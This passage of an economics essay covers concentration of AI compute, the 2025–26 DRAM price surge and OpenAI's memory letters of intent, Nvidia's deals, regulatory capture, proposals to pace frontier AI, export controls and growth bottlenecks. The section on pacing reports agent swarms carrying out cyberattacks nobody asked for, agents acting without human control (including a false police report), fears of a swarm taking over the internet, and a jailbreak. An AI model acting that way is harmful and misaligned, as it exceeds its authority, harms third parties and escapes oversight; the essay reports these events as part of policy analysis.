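The central estimates for the five developers add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, but not all were running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were in operation and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, the total falls to 12 million and their share rises to 51%. Epoch AI concluded that the five probably had less than half, and that OpenAI had between 10% and 15%. The likely users of the rest include smaller developers, companies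 running freely available models, and recommendation systems.

This supports the claim that no developer holds most of the stock, but the leaders' share could still rise quickly over the next few years. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, the two leading companies start with a combined 20% of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples every year while the world total triples. Their share would reach 27% after one year, 47% after three and 84% after five.

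It could not keep rising for much longer than that. Once the leaders hold most of the total, they can grow only as fast as the world makes chips. To go on quadrupling, they would need the whole industry's capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

This is a real aggregate limit, but it would take full effect only after two companies had acquired most of the world's AI compute. It would also change how they compete. At present, a fast-growing developer can outbid an advertising business for chips. Once little is left to take from businesses like that, each extra chip has to come from another leading developer, so denying supply to a rival becomes more rewarding.

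Compute is already scarce. The price of renting AI processors rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause.

### OpenAI's letters of intent

Companies that design their own chips depend less on Nvidia. Google and Amazon have designed theirs for years, and OpenAI unveiled its first chip, Jalapeno, in June 2026. Euronext reported that OpenAI had designed it with Broadcom and that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, would make it. But all these chips need memory, which very few companies supply.

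The main kind of memory chip is DRAM, the working memory in nearly every computer and phone. AI processors also use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked DRAM chips so that data can move faster. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90% of the world's DRAM, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A new factory costs $15–20 billion and usually takes several years to start production. Inputs like this are the easiest to use against rivals, as discussed in the previous section.

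On 1 October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met South Korea's president and the chairmen of Samsung and SK in Seoul. The two chipmakers signed letters of intent to supply memory for Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI’s Stargate project taps Samsung, SK Hynix for chip supply* (2025). Such letters do not normally oblige anyone to buy or sell.

The parties gave different accounts of the number that drew attention, 900,000 wafers a month. A wafer is the disc of silicon from which a manufacturer cuts chips. OpenAI (2025) presented the number as a target for the two chipmakers' planned expansion of production. Samsung's announcement, reprinted in Interface Media's *Samsung and OpenAI Announce Strategic Partnership*, presented it as a level OpenAI's demand might reach. A South Korean presidential adviser said that OpenAI wanted to order 900,000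 wafers in 2029, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Samsung, SK Hynix set to supply chips to OpenAI’s Stargate project* (2025).

The claim that 900,000 wafers a month equals 40% of world output seems to have begun with the technology site Tom's Hardware, which said it might be around 40% of all DRAM. TrendForce's *OpenAI’s Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* repeated the estimate, and CSIS later used the same figure. If it is right, the world makes about 2.25 million DRAM wafers a month. By one estimate, Samsung and SK Hynix could together make about 1.3 million a month in February 2026, so the 900,000 would have taken more than two thirds of their capacity. They could not have supplied that much at once without abandoning most of their other customers.

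The plans then became less certain. In March 2026 Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to enlarge Stargate's main site in Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 to 2 gigawatts, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy*. At the end of October Altman returned to South Korea, met about 50 Samsung executives and had lunch with SK's chairman. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* reported a few days later that neither company had announced a new memory deal. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) still described the 900,000 as a production target, not a binding order.

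### A year of rising memory prices

Meanwhile, the contract price of one common DRAM memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. It also cites estimates from the market research firm Counterpoint that global DRAM revenue was just under $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% higher than a year earlier. The amount of memory shipped rose by only about 4% in the quarter, so nearly all of the extra revenue came from higher prices. Shipments of phones and personal computers fell by about 20%.

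Prices were still rising in November, though more slowly. TrendForce, another market research firm, expected contract prices for conventional DRAM to rise 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports that TrendForce gave two reasons for the slowdown: long-term agreements capped the price of nearly half of all purchases, and computer and phone makers could not absorb much larger price increases. For 2027, TrendForce forecast smaller increases each quarter, falling to between 0% and 5% in the second half, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

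Memory has become a large part of the cost of AI. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) put DRAM and flash storage at 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, and forecast 68% for 2027. A company whose contract caps memory prices therefore has a growing advantage over one without a cap. The effect is the same as deliberately raising rivals' costs, even if nobody planned it.

### Hoarding, shortage or cartel

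Burch (2026), in *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?*, makes the fullest case that OpenAI may have meant to deny memory to others. The article comes from the research arm of an investment firm. It takes the 900,000 wafers a month as a firm purchase, which comes to 10.8 million a year. It then estimates that 10 gigawatts of Stargate data centres would need about 3 million wafers, less than 30% of that. (The article's own inputs, 3 million circuit boards with half a wafer's worth of memory each, give 1.5 million, which would make the surplus even larger.)

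Burch says the simplest explanation is that OpenAI was buying well ahead of its needs. The article also suggests a more sinister one, that OpenAI was cornering memory to stop people from running AI on their own phones and laptops. Even a small language model can need around 14 gigabytes of memory, more than an iPhone has. If memory stays expensive, device makers will be slow to add more, and their customers will keep paying for AI that runs in data centres.

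The motive is conceivable. On a podcast in the autumn of 2026, Altman called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's limited DRAM sat in personal computers. After a backlash, he said people had taken the remark out of context and he wanted them to have plenty of memory.

The evidence of an actual attempt is weak, however. Unlike the Hunts, who held silver and binding contracts for more, OpenAI had only letters, which gave it no memory and no power to stop Samsung from selling to others. Burch's surplus exists only if OpenAI had to take all 900,000 wafers every month from the start, but the adviser in Seoul had spoken of 2029. The timing also fits the theory poorly, because by Burch's own account Micron had raised its prices by 30% in September 2025, before anybody signed the letters.

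OpenAI's main competitors also kept their supply. North American cloud companies signed multi-year agreements and then ordered more, and TrendForce named those extra orders as the main reason prices rose in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI was still looking for memory a year after the letters, and Jie reports that the shortage had given suppliers more bargaining power. A successful corner should have left OpenAI in a better position.

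The simpler explanation is that demand outran capacity. CSIS expected Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to spend roughly $650 billion on AI data centres in 2026, three times as much as in 2024, and expected data centres to take about 70% of the world's memory output. SK Hynix told investors in the autumn that customers wanted more than twice the HBM it could supply. Samsung had sold all its HBM for 2027. New factories were years away, so prices would have risen steeply even without OpenAI's letters.

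The letters may still have made the shortage worse. A buyer who hears that one customer wants 40% of the world's memory has good reason to order early and extra, and if many buyers do so, the shortage arrives sooner. DRAM inventories fell from 9.5 weeks of supply in July 2025 to three weeks in early December. Nobody can say how much of that fall was due to the announcement and how much to data centre construction. An analyst cited by The Deep Dive predicted that prices would ease if OpenAI cut its investment and left its agreements unfulfilled. Prices had not eased by November 2026, despite the cancelled expansion in Texas, which suggests that other buyers' demand was enough to keep them up.

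OpenAI alarmed the whole memory market by publishing a target, so it is not a price-taker, whatever it intended and even if it gained nothing. The price of memory therefore can't be treated as independent of what any one company does.

In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, some buyers accuse the three manufacturers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, of agreeing to hold back supply. TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring* (2026) summarises their argument that in a competitive market at least one of the three would have raised its output to win sales from the others. The buyers also cite a customer's report that all three sent nearly identical questionnaires at almost the same time, asking what customers planned to do with their memory.

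In November a Californian judge, Noël Wise, refused to dismiss the case. Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit* notes that the ruling does not mean the companies are guilty. Samsung and Hynix pleaded guilty to fixing DRAM prices between 1998 and 2002, but the manufacturers defeated a similar lawsuit over later price rises.

The buyers' argument about output is weaker than it sounds, because a few large firms can restrict output without an agreement, as in Cournot's model. The market research company IDC (2026) attributes the shortage mainly to AI demand but says the big producers made it worse through "deliberate supply discipline", putting profit ahead of volume.

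Forecasters disagree about whether manufacturers are increasingly restricting DRAM supply. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that manufacturers are restricting shipments and that industry sources expect the leading firms' supply to shrink by 30–50% over the next two or three quarters. TrendForce, however, expects shipments to grow as factories expand.

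High prices have attracted some competition. Evertiq reports that three small Taiwanese makers of older types of memory, Nanya, Winbond and PSMC, increased their revenue by between 49% and 74% in a single quarter as the big firms moved on to newer products. CXMT, a Chinese company, is already the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, and Apple has argued that it should be allowed to use Chinese memory, which US security restrictions make difficult. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, raises the risk that the industry will end up with too many factories. So the supply of memory may well grow in response to high prices, but several years too late for the buyers who needed it in 2026.

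Those buyers were mostly small. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* reports that hyperscalers get priority and can afford the higher prices, while smaller companies, universities and even governments face reduced access to compute. It may hardly matter to a university that cannot buy memory whether somebody meant to exclude it, but a shortage and deliberate exclusion need different remedies. New factories will end a shortage, but a company that controls access can withhold their output too.

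### Nvidia's deals

Suppliers, like buyers, can shut out competitors. The US Justice Department has made inquiries into two deals by Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors, though an inquiry is not a finding that the company broke the law. One deal is a licence to use technology from Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models. The other is Nvidia's reported purchase of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data.

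Groq announced in December 2025 that its licence to Nvidia was non-exclusive, and Nvidia said it was not acquiring the company. However, Groq's founder and other senior staff moved to Nvidia as part of the deal. A chip design is worth much less to a competitor without the people who know how to improve it, so a deal of this kind can weaken a potential rival even if other firms can still license the technology.

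Hugging Face does not make chips, so it raises a different issue. Its owner could favour models and software that run best on one company's processors, making it less convenient for developers to switch to a competitor's. Whether that would amount to foreclosure depends on how easily developers could move to a different site.

Nvidia has also financed some of its customers. In September 2025 it said it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, Free Malaysia Today reported. It has paused financing cloud firms. Critics have long accused Nvidia of using such money to prop up demand for its chips, and TechSpot mentions a recent report that it did so to keep prices high. Nvidia told analysts in November 2025 that it did not rely on financing customers to increase its revenue.

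This kind of financing can spread ownership of compute or concentrate power over it. A small cloud company that cannot borrow cheaply from a bank may need Nvidia's help to buy chips and so compete with the hyperscalers. But a supplier that chooses which customers to finance also influences which of them survive. If Nvidia's chips are also scarce, a customer that depends on it for both chips and money will think carefully before trying a rival's processor.

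### How market power can harm displaced workers twice

A company with market power over AI can do harm without refusing anyone access. Using a model, the economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton found in 2025 that such power can harm displaced workers twice. The workers lose income when AI takes over their jobs, and then miss out on the lower prices that AI could have brought them as customers.

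Suppose a translator earns 100 and spends all of it, including 40 on services that AI can take over. AI does the work for a tenth of what human labour costs. The translator loses her job and finds another that pays 70.

If several companies sell equally good AI, competition brings its price down to what it costs to run. The firms that use it compete too, so they pass the saving on. The services that cost the translator 40 now cost 4, so she can buy everything she bought before for 64 and have 6 left over, despite the pay cut.

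Now suppose one company controls the AI and charges just under the cost of human labour. Employers still replace the translator, because AI is slightly cheaper. But the services she buys still cost nearly 40, so her old standard of living still costs nearly 100 and she is 30 short. The technology and the job losses are the same in both cases, but here the AI supplier keeps the difference of about 36.

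The supplier's price has a ceiling, because employers can go back to hiring people. A cheap substitute limited the component owner's price in the same way in the first section's example. Here the limit helps workers little, because the substitute is their own labour. If displaced translators offer to work for 60, the supplier has to charge less than 60, but the translators get their jobs back only by accepting lower pay than before.

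Market power can also protect some jobs. Human labour might cost 80 for one task and 30 for another. A supplier that must set a single price for AI may choose 79 and leave the cheaper task to people, whereas competing suppliers would charge 10 and take over both. The high price benefits the people who keep their jobs at the expense of everyone who buys the work. This protection disappears if the supplier can set a different price for each task. It can then charge 79 for one and 29 for the other and take over both, while customers save almost nothing.

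## The argument that law and governments keep markets open

A sole supplier of AI that kept its price just below the cost of human work would have to worry about governments as well as competitors. Competition law bans companies from fixing prices together and from shutting rivals out. Liability law makes them pay for damage they cause, and regulators can set conditions for selling a product. Someone who accepts that markets can fail in all the ways described so far can still argue that the law corrects those failures from outside the market.

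There are good historical examples of law keeping markets open. US courts broke up Standard Oil in 1911, and the telephone monopoly AT&T gave up its local networks in 1984 to settle a government lawsuit. New exchange rules ended the Hunts' silver buying almost immediately. The Justice Department is already asking about Nvidia's deals. Some people doubt that the AI market needs much correction. In *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, Chilson (2025) told a congressional subcommittee that competition in AI was thriving.

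The law can also deter offenders without catching all of them. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case in the United States recover three times what they lost. Suppose an illegal agreement earns a company $100 and costs its customers $100. The company owes $300 if it loses in court, so it should expect the agreement to lose money whenever the chance of losing the case is above one in three.

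That calculation treats the law as fixed. In *Antitrust After the Coming Wave*, Crane (2024) expects AI and other new technologies to erode the assumptions on which antitrust law rests. A more basic weakness is that companies can influence the law itself. If getting a rule changed costs a company less than the rule does, the rule does not constrain the company as the argument requires.

### Stigler's theory of regulation

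The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. A government can give an industry subsidies, keep out newcomers, suppress substitutes for its products and fix its prices. In return, the industry offers politicians votes and money.

The reason is that the gains from such a rule go to a few firms while the costs are spread over many people. Suppose a licensing rule makes a million customers pay $12 a year more for a service. Five firms gain $2 million each, and the other $2 million goes on paperwork. The customers lose more than the firms gain, but no customer would sensibly spend more than $12 fighting the rule, and even an afternoon spent reading the draft is worth more than that. Each firm would spend up to $2 million to get it passed. If the same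 $10 million went to 10,000 small firms, each would gain only $1,000 and would prefer to leave the lobbying to the others. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so it is much closer to the five-firm case.

The Chicago argument that exclusion costs too much also does not apply to the exclusion by law that Stigler's theory describes, because a law does not need the customers' agreement. A monopolist that obtains a licensing law pays only for the campaign to get it passed.

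Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because lorries took freight from them, while farmers who owned lorries wanted high ones. Limits tended to be higher in states with more farm lorries, and in states where railways mostly carried goods over long distances, where lorries did not yet threaten them much. He also pointed out that the federal airline board had not let in any new long-distance carriers since its creation in 1938.

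That example became evidence against him seven years later, in 1978, when Congress took away the board's control over routes and fares even though most of the large airlines opposed the change. Congress had also passed car safety and clean air laws that put heavy costs on a few manufacturers to benefit everybody else. The political scientist James Q. Wilson credited such laws to campaigners and politicians who make a name for themselves by rousing the scattered majority. Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's theory in 1976, showed that even a regulator who cares only about votes usually won't let an industry charge the full monopoly price, because angry customers also vote.

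So an industry's support for a rule does not prove that the industry has captured it. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a stricter test. There must be evidence that the rule departs from the public interest in the industry's favour, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that both Baptists and bootleggers supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The bootleggers benefited because the bans shut down their legal competitors for a day, but their motives had no bearing on whether the Baptists were right about alcohol.

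### The call for a slower pace

Both kinds of motive may be behind the dispute over slowing AI down. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on developers to improve their models more slowly. Its reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody asked for, including one on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6–12 months.

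The essay proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second step would be legally difficult without government support.

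The second step would be as hard to sustain as the four Cournot firms' agreement to hold back output, because any company could gain by breaking it. A developer that slows down alone loses customers, so even one that sincerely wants to slow down has reason to seek an agreement. But a cartel would want much the same agreement. If the leading companies all promise not to improve their products too fast, they can spend less without fearing that a rival will overtake them. Such promises are hard to keep, which protects customers from cartels but also undermines safety pacts.

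*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had already warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the 1890 US law against agreements that restrain trade. They argue that a slowdown would make paid AI subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They want triple damages and a court order to stop the coordination.

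The plaintiffs' evidence is nearly all public. Stan (2026) describes the sequence of events in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

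The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied that antitrust law does not allow the defence that competition is itself unreasonable. The AI companies could answer that they are setting a safety standard and competing in every other way, but an agreed limit on the rate of progress would be harder to defend than an agreed test.

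### The request for an exemption

Some senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, Gold (2026) reported in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for what Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes as a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors away from a company's profits.

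Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions. But asking for both is weak evidence of bad faith, because a company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down would ask the government to require a slowdown and, failing that, to let companies agree on one.

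The breadth of the exemption is more revealing, because a waiver for conversations about safety tests would let companies do little harm to customers, while a broad exemption could cover talks about prices and release dates. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of contributors. One of the answers they could choose was that existing law can already recognise genuine and narrow safety cooperation. If that is correct, the companies need official guidance more than an exemption.

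The companies have also faced legal pressure from the opposite side. In a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in November by Platkin LLP and other lawyers, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations sued the same four developers and Meta in a Californian court. Their case begins with the July attacks and other incidents in which AI agents acted without human control, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. Neither lawsuit needed a regulator's approval, which is a strength of the legal reassurance because a company that has won over an agency can still be sued.

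### Anthropic's draft bill

A company can also try to change what the judge may do. In October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

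Independent evaluators would have to report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay these evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that the evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

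Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to stop a model, and the court would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would hurt its developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. The draft would also override several state laws on frontier AI, and stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim thinks the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, though he praises its provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

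Anthropic said the draft contained policies it had openly supported since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

Stigler would expect an industry to ask for rules that keep newcomers out, but the draft does little to exclude them. A newcomer could hire a cheap, self-certified evaluator as easily as Anthropic could. The draft mainly protects developers from the government. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. Even if a company has good reason for that fear, it may still be shaping the law to suit itself.

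### Safety measure or barrier to entry

The opposite accusation is that safety rules are too strict and will crush small competitors. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares such rules to a drug approval process that branded drug makers designed to keep out cheap copies.

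Motives are hard to observe, but the content of a rule is not.

| | Points to a safety measure | Points to a barrier to entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | The leading developers | Smaller developers and customers |
| Entrants | Free to catch up | Face large costs before they can sell anything |
| Who enforces it | An agency or court the leaders did not choose | The leaders, or people they pay |
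| Duration | Lapses unless lawmakers renew it | Outlasts the danger |

Fixed costs burden small companies more than large ones. A $5 million audit takes 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. In a post archived by The Code, Amodei replied to the charge of capture by pointing to SB 53, a Californian law that Anthropic supported and that exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. For any company above that line, the same audit would cost at most 1% of revenue. The FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill, also sets its requirements by the size of the developer, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. Judged by how they treat small companies, both measures look more like safety rules than attempts at capture.

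A limit on the pace of development could shrink the leader's advantage or let it keep growing. Suppose the leading developer scores 100 on some measure of capability and improves by 20 points a month, while a challenger scores 60 and improves by 15. With no limit, the gap grows from 40 points to 70 in six months. If a rule limits whoever is in front to 10 points a month, the gap shrinks to 10 in six months, and the challenger catches up after eight. If everyone agrees to halve their pace instead, the gap still grows to 55 in six months.

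Amodei's post favours the first kind of limit, which would slow the best models and leave those catching up alone. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. This would set the leader back most. But the September essay also promised that coordination would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which sounds more like everyone halving their pace. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

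The companies' proposals do worse on enforcement. Amodei compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf answered that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The draft bill would let developers choose and pay their evaluators, and only Congress could strengthen it later. Laws like that can last a long time, as the airline board did when it controlled entry for forty years.

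The plans for limiting pace mostly pass the tests on cost and entry, but the draft bill does badly on enforcement and duration. A broad exemption would be the most worrying of the three because it would let the leading companies settle the terms among themselves. The administration has mocked the request, which is some evidence that the companies do not control Washington.

### States that control the hubs

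However, the US government has its own aims. It can close a market in a day, and a company with the right information can prompt it to do so. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic shut off access to its two newest models because the government had just put export controls on them. Techdirt reports that the government acted because of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, which it had learned about from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors.

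The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how states do this across borders in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argued that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers join where most others already are. If ten banks send all their messages through one hub, a bank that the hub expels can't reach any of the others, whereas a bank with direct links to the other nine would still have eight after losing one. Many scholars had instead expected trade to make countries so dependent on one another that none could bully the rest.

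A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can see every cell. The state can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and the European Union. Farrell and Newman add that a state with a hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies capable of using it.

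The advanced chip industry has several such hubs. Nvidia designs most of the processors, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. All three rely on American technology, and the United States claims legal authority over many foreign products made with it. In October 2022 it began requiring licences for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Licences serve both purposes Farrell and Newman describe, because the government can refuse applications and learns from them who wants the chips.

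Chinese developers could still rent Nvidia chips in other countries, but a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The Business Times reported that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access completely.

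A state can also charge for access, like the component owner in the first section. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 processor to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25% of the revenue. US companies also have an interest in the terms of such sales. Amodei wants the United States to maintain its export controls, which would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors whether or not they made anyone safer.

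### How the targets respond

The targets of these controls are strategic actors too. China first stockpiled chips. In 2023 its large internet companies ordered $5 billion worth from Nvidia because they feared tighter rules, the Financial Times reported. China also paid for substitutes, and that August Huawei released a phone with a processor more advanced than many American officials had thought China could make under the controls. In 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly told companies to stop buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed, which guaranteed customers for Chinese chipmakers.

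China then retaliated through a hub of its own, the refining of rare earths. These seventeen metals go into the magnets in electric motors, disk drives and missiles. Several countries mine them, but China does about 90% of the refining. In April 2025, days after the United States announced steep new tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of the metals. Ford ran out of magnets in May and had to stop production at a Chicago plant for a week. In July Washington allowed Nvidia to resume sales of a weaker chip, the H20, to China, and the US commerce secretary linked that decision to the talks about magnets.

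In October 2025 China went further and claimed authority over foreign goods that contained even small amounts of its rare earths, much as the United States does with chips. It planned to review exports for advanced chipmaking case by case. Three weeks later, after each government had found that the other could stop something it needed, the two agreed to a one-year truce that suspended these rules and a recent extension of American export controls.

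Using a chokepoint also tends to weaken it. In 2010, China held back rare earths from Japan during a dispute over a fishing boat. Prices soared, manufacturers found ways to use less, and Japan helped finance Lynas, an Australian producer. Over roughly the next decade, China's share of Japan's supply fell from around 90% to about 60%. The argument that high profits attract competitors held up fairly well in this case over ten years.

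It works less well over two or three years. A factory with six months of magnets in its warehouse can keep running through a short dispute, but if a new refinery takes three years to build, the stockpile covers only a sixth of the wait. The owner of the hub can also ruin new producers by letting prices fall again. Molycorp, which had reopened an American mine after the 2010 crisis, went bankrupt in 2015. When the US Defense Department bought a stake in the mine's next owner in 2025, it guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years.

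A legal challenge to China's earlier limits on rare-earth exports did eventually succeed. The United States, the European Union and Japan complained to the World Trade Organization in March 2012 and won, and the ruling survived appeal in every respect that mattered. China dropped its quotas at the start of 2015, long after prices had collapsed. A country that loses such a case today can still appeal, but the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked every new appointment.

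## The argument that bottlenecks limit how fast AI can grow

When Ford's Chicago plant ran out of magnets, extra steel or workers would not have helped. Economists call inputs complements when more of one is of little use without more of the other. The main reassuring argument about AI takeoff, the period when AI begins to sharply speed up its own development or economic growth, depends on inputs being complements. Nearly everything people produce needs many inputs. If AI makes some of these abundant, the ones that stay scarce will determine how fast output can grow.

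The argument applies both to the whole economy, where the scarce input might be nurses, electricity or building permits, and to AI research, where it might be chips for experiments or good scientific judgement. Economists have better evidence for this limit than for most other limits. But bottlenecks constrain a strategic actor only if the inputs stay scarce whatever that actor does, and if harm grows no faster than output.

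### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s William Baumol and William Bowen studied why orchestras and theatres were always short of money. Four musicians take as long to play a string quartet as they did two centuries ago, while a factory worker now produces many times as much in an hour. Orchestras have to raise musicians' pay roughly in line with factory pay, or the musicians leave.

Suppose a shirt and a concert ticket each take an hour of work. If machines then let a worker make ten shirts an hour, the ticket will cost as much as ten shirts. People who still want concerts spend a growing share of their income on them, and economic growth slows towards the rate of the activities where productivity rises most slowly. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

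Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). If AI took over the discovery of new ideas, it could in principle set off a growth singularity, in which output heads towards infinity within a finite time. But in their account, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises it, the sectors that are hard to improve keep growth within bounds. In 2025, Benjamin Jones made the same point about research, arguing that if some steps in a project are hard to speed up, they limit how many more ideas AI can produce.

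### A cap on output

A small formula shows how this works. Suppose output *Y* needs two inputs, *A*, which AI can supply, and *B*, which it cannot:

*Y* = 1/(0.5/*A* + 0.5/*B*)

Economists call this a constant-elasticity production function. The two inputs have equal weights, and the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is one half. If *A* becomes 1% cheaper relative to *B*, buyers increase their use of *A* relative to *B* by only about 0.5%.

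Now *B* stays at 1 while AI makes *A* more and more plentiful. The incomes below assume that each unit of an input earns what one more unit would add to output.

| *A* | Output | Share of income going to *B*'s owners | Income of *B*'s owners | Income of *A*'s owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 90% | 1.62 | 0.18 |
| 99 | 1.98 | 99% | 1.96 | 0.02 |

Output can never reach 2, however much *A* there is, but this cap does not limit everyone's income equally. When total output almost doubles, the income of *B*'s owners almost quadruples, while that of *A*'s owners falls by 96%.

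The cap depends heavily on the elasticity, σ. With equal weights, unlimited *A* multiplies output by 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 1.35 if σ is 0.3, 8 if it is 0.75 and 512 if it is 0.9. If σ is 1 or more, there is no cap.

### Weak links in the American economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026) give the most detailed version of the argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They model the economy as a long list of essential tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them. They call the tasks weak links because the scarcest one limits total output.

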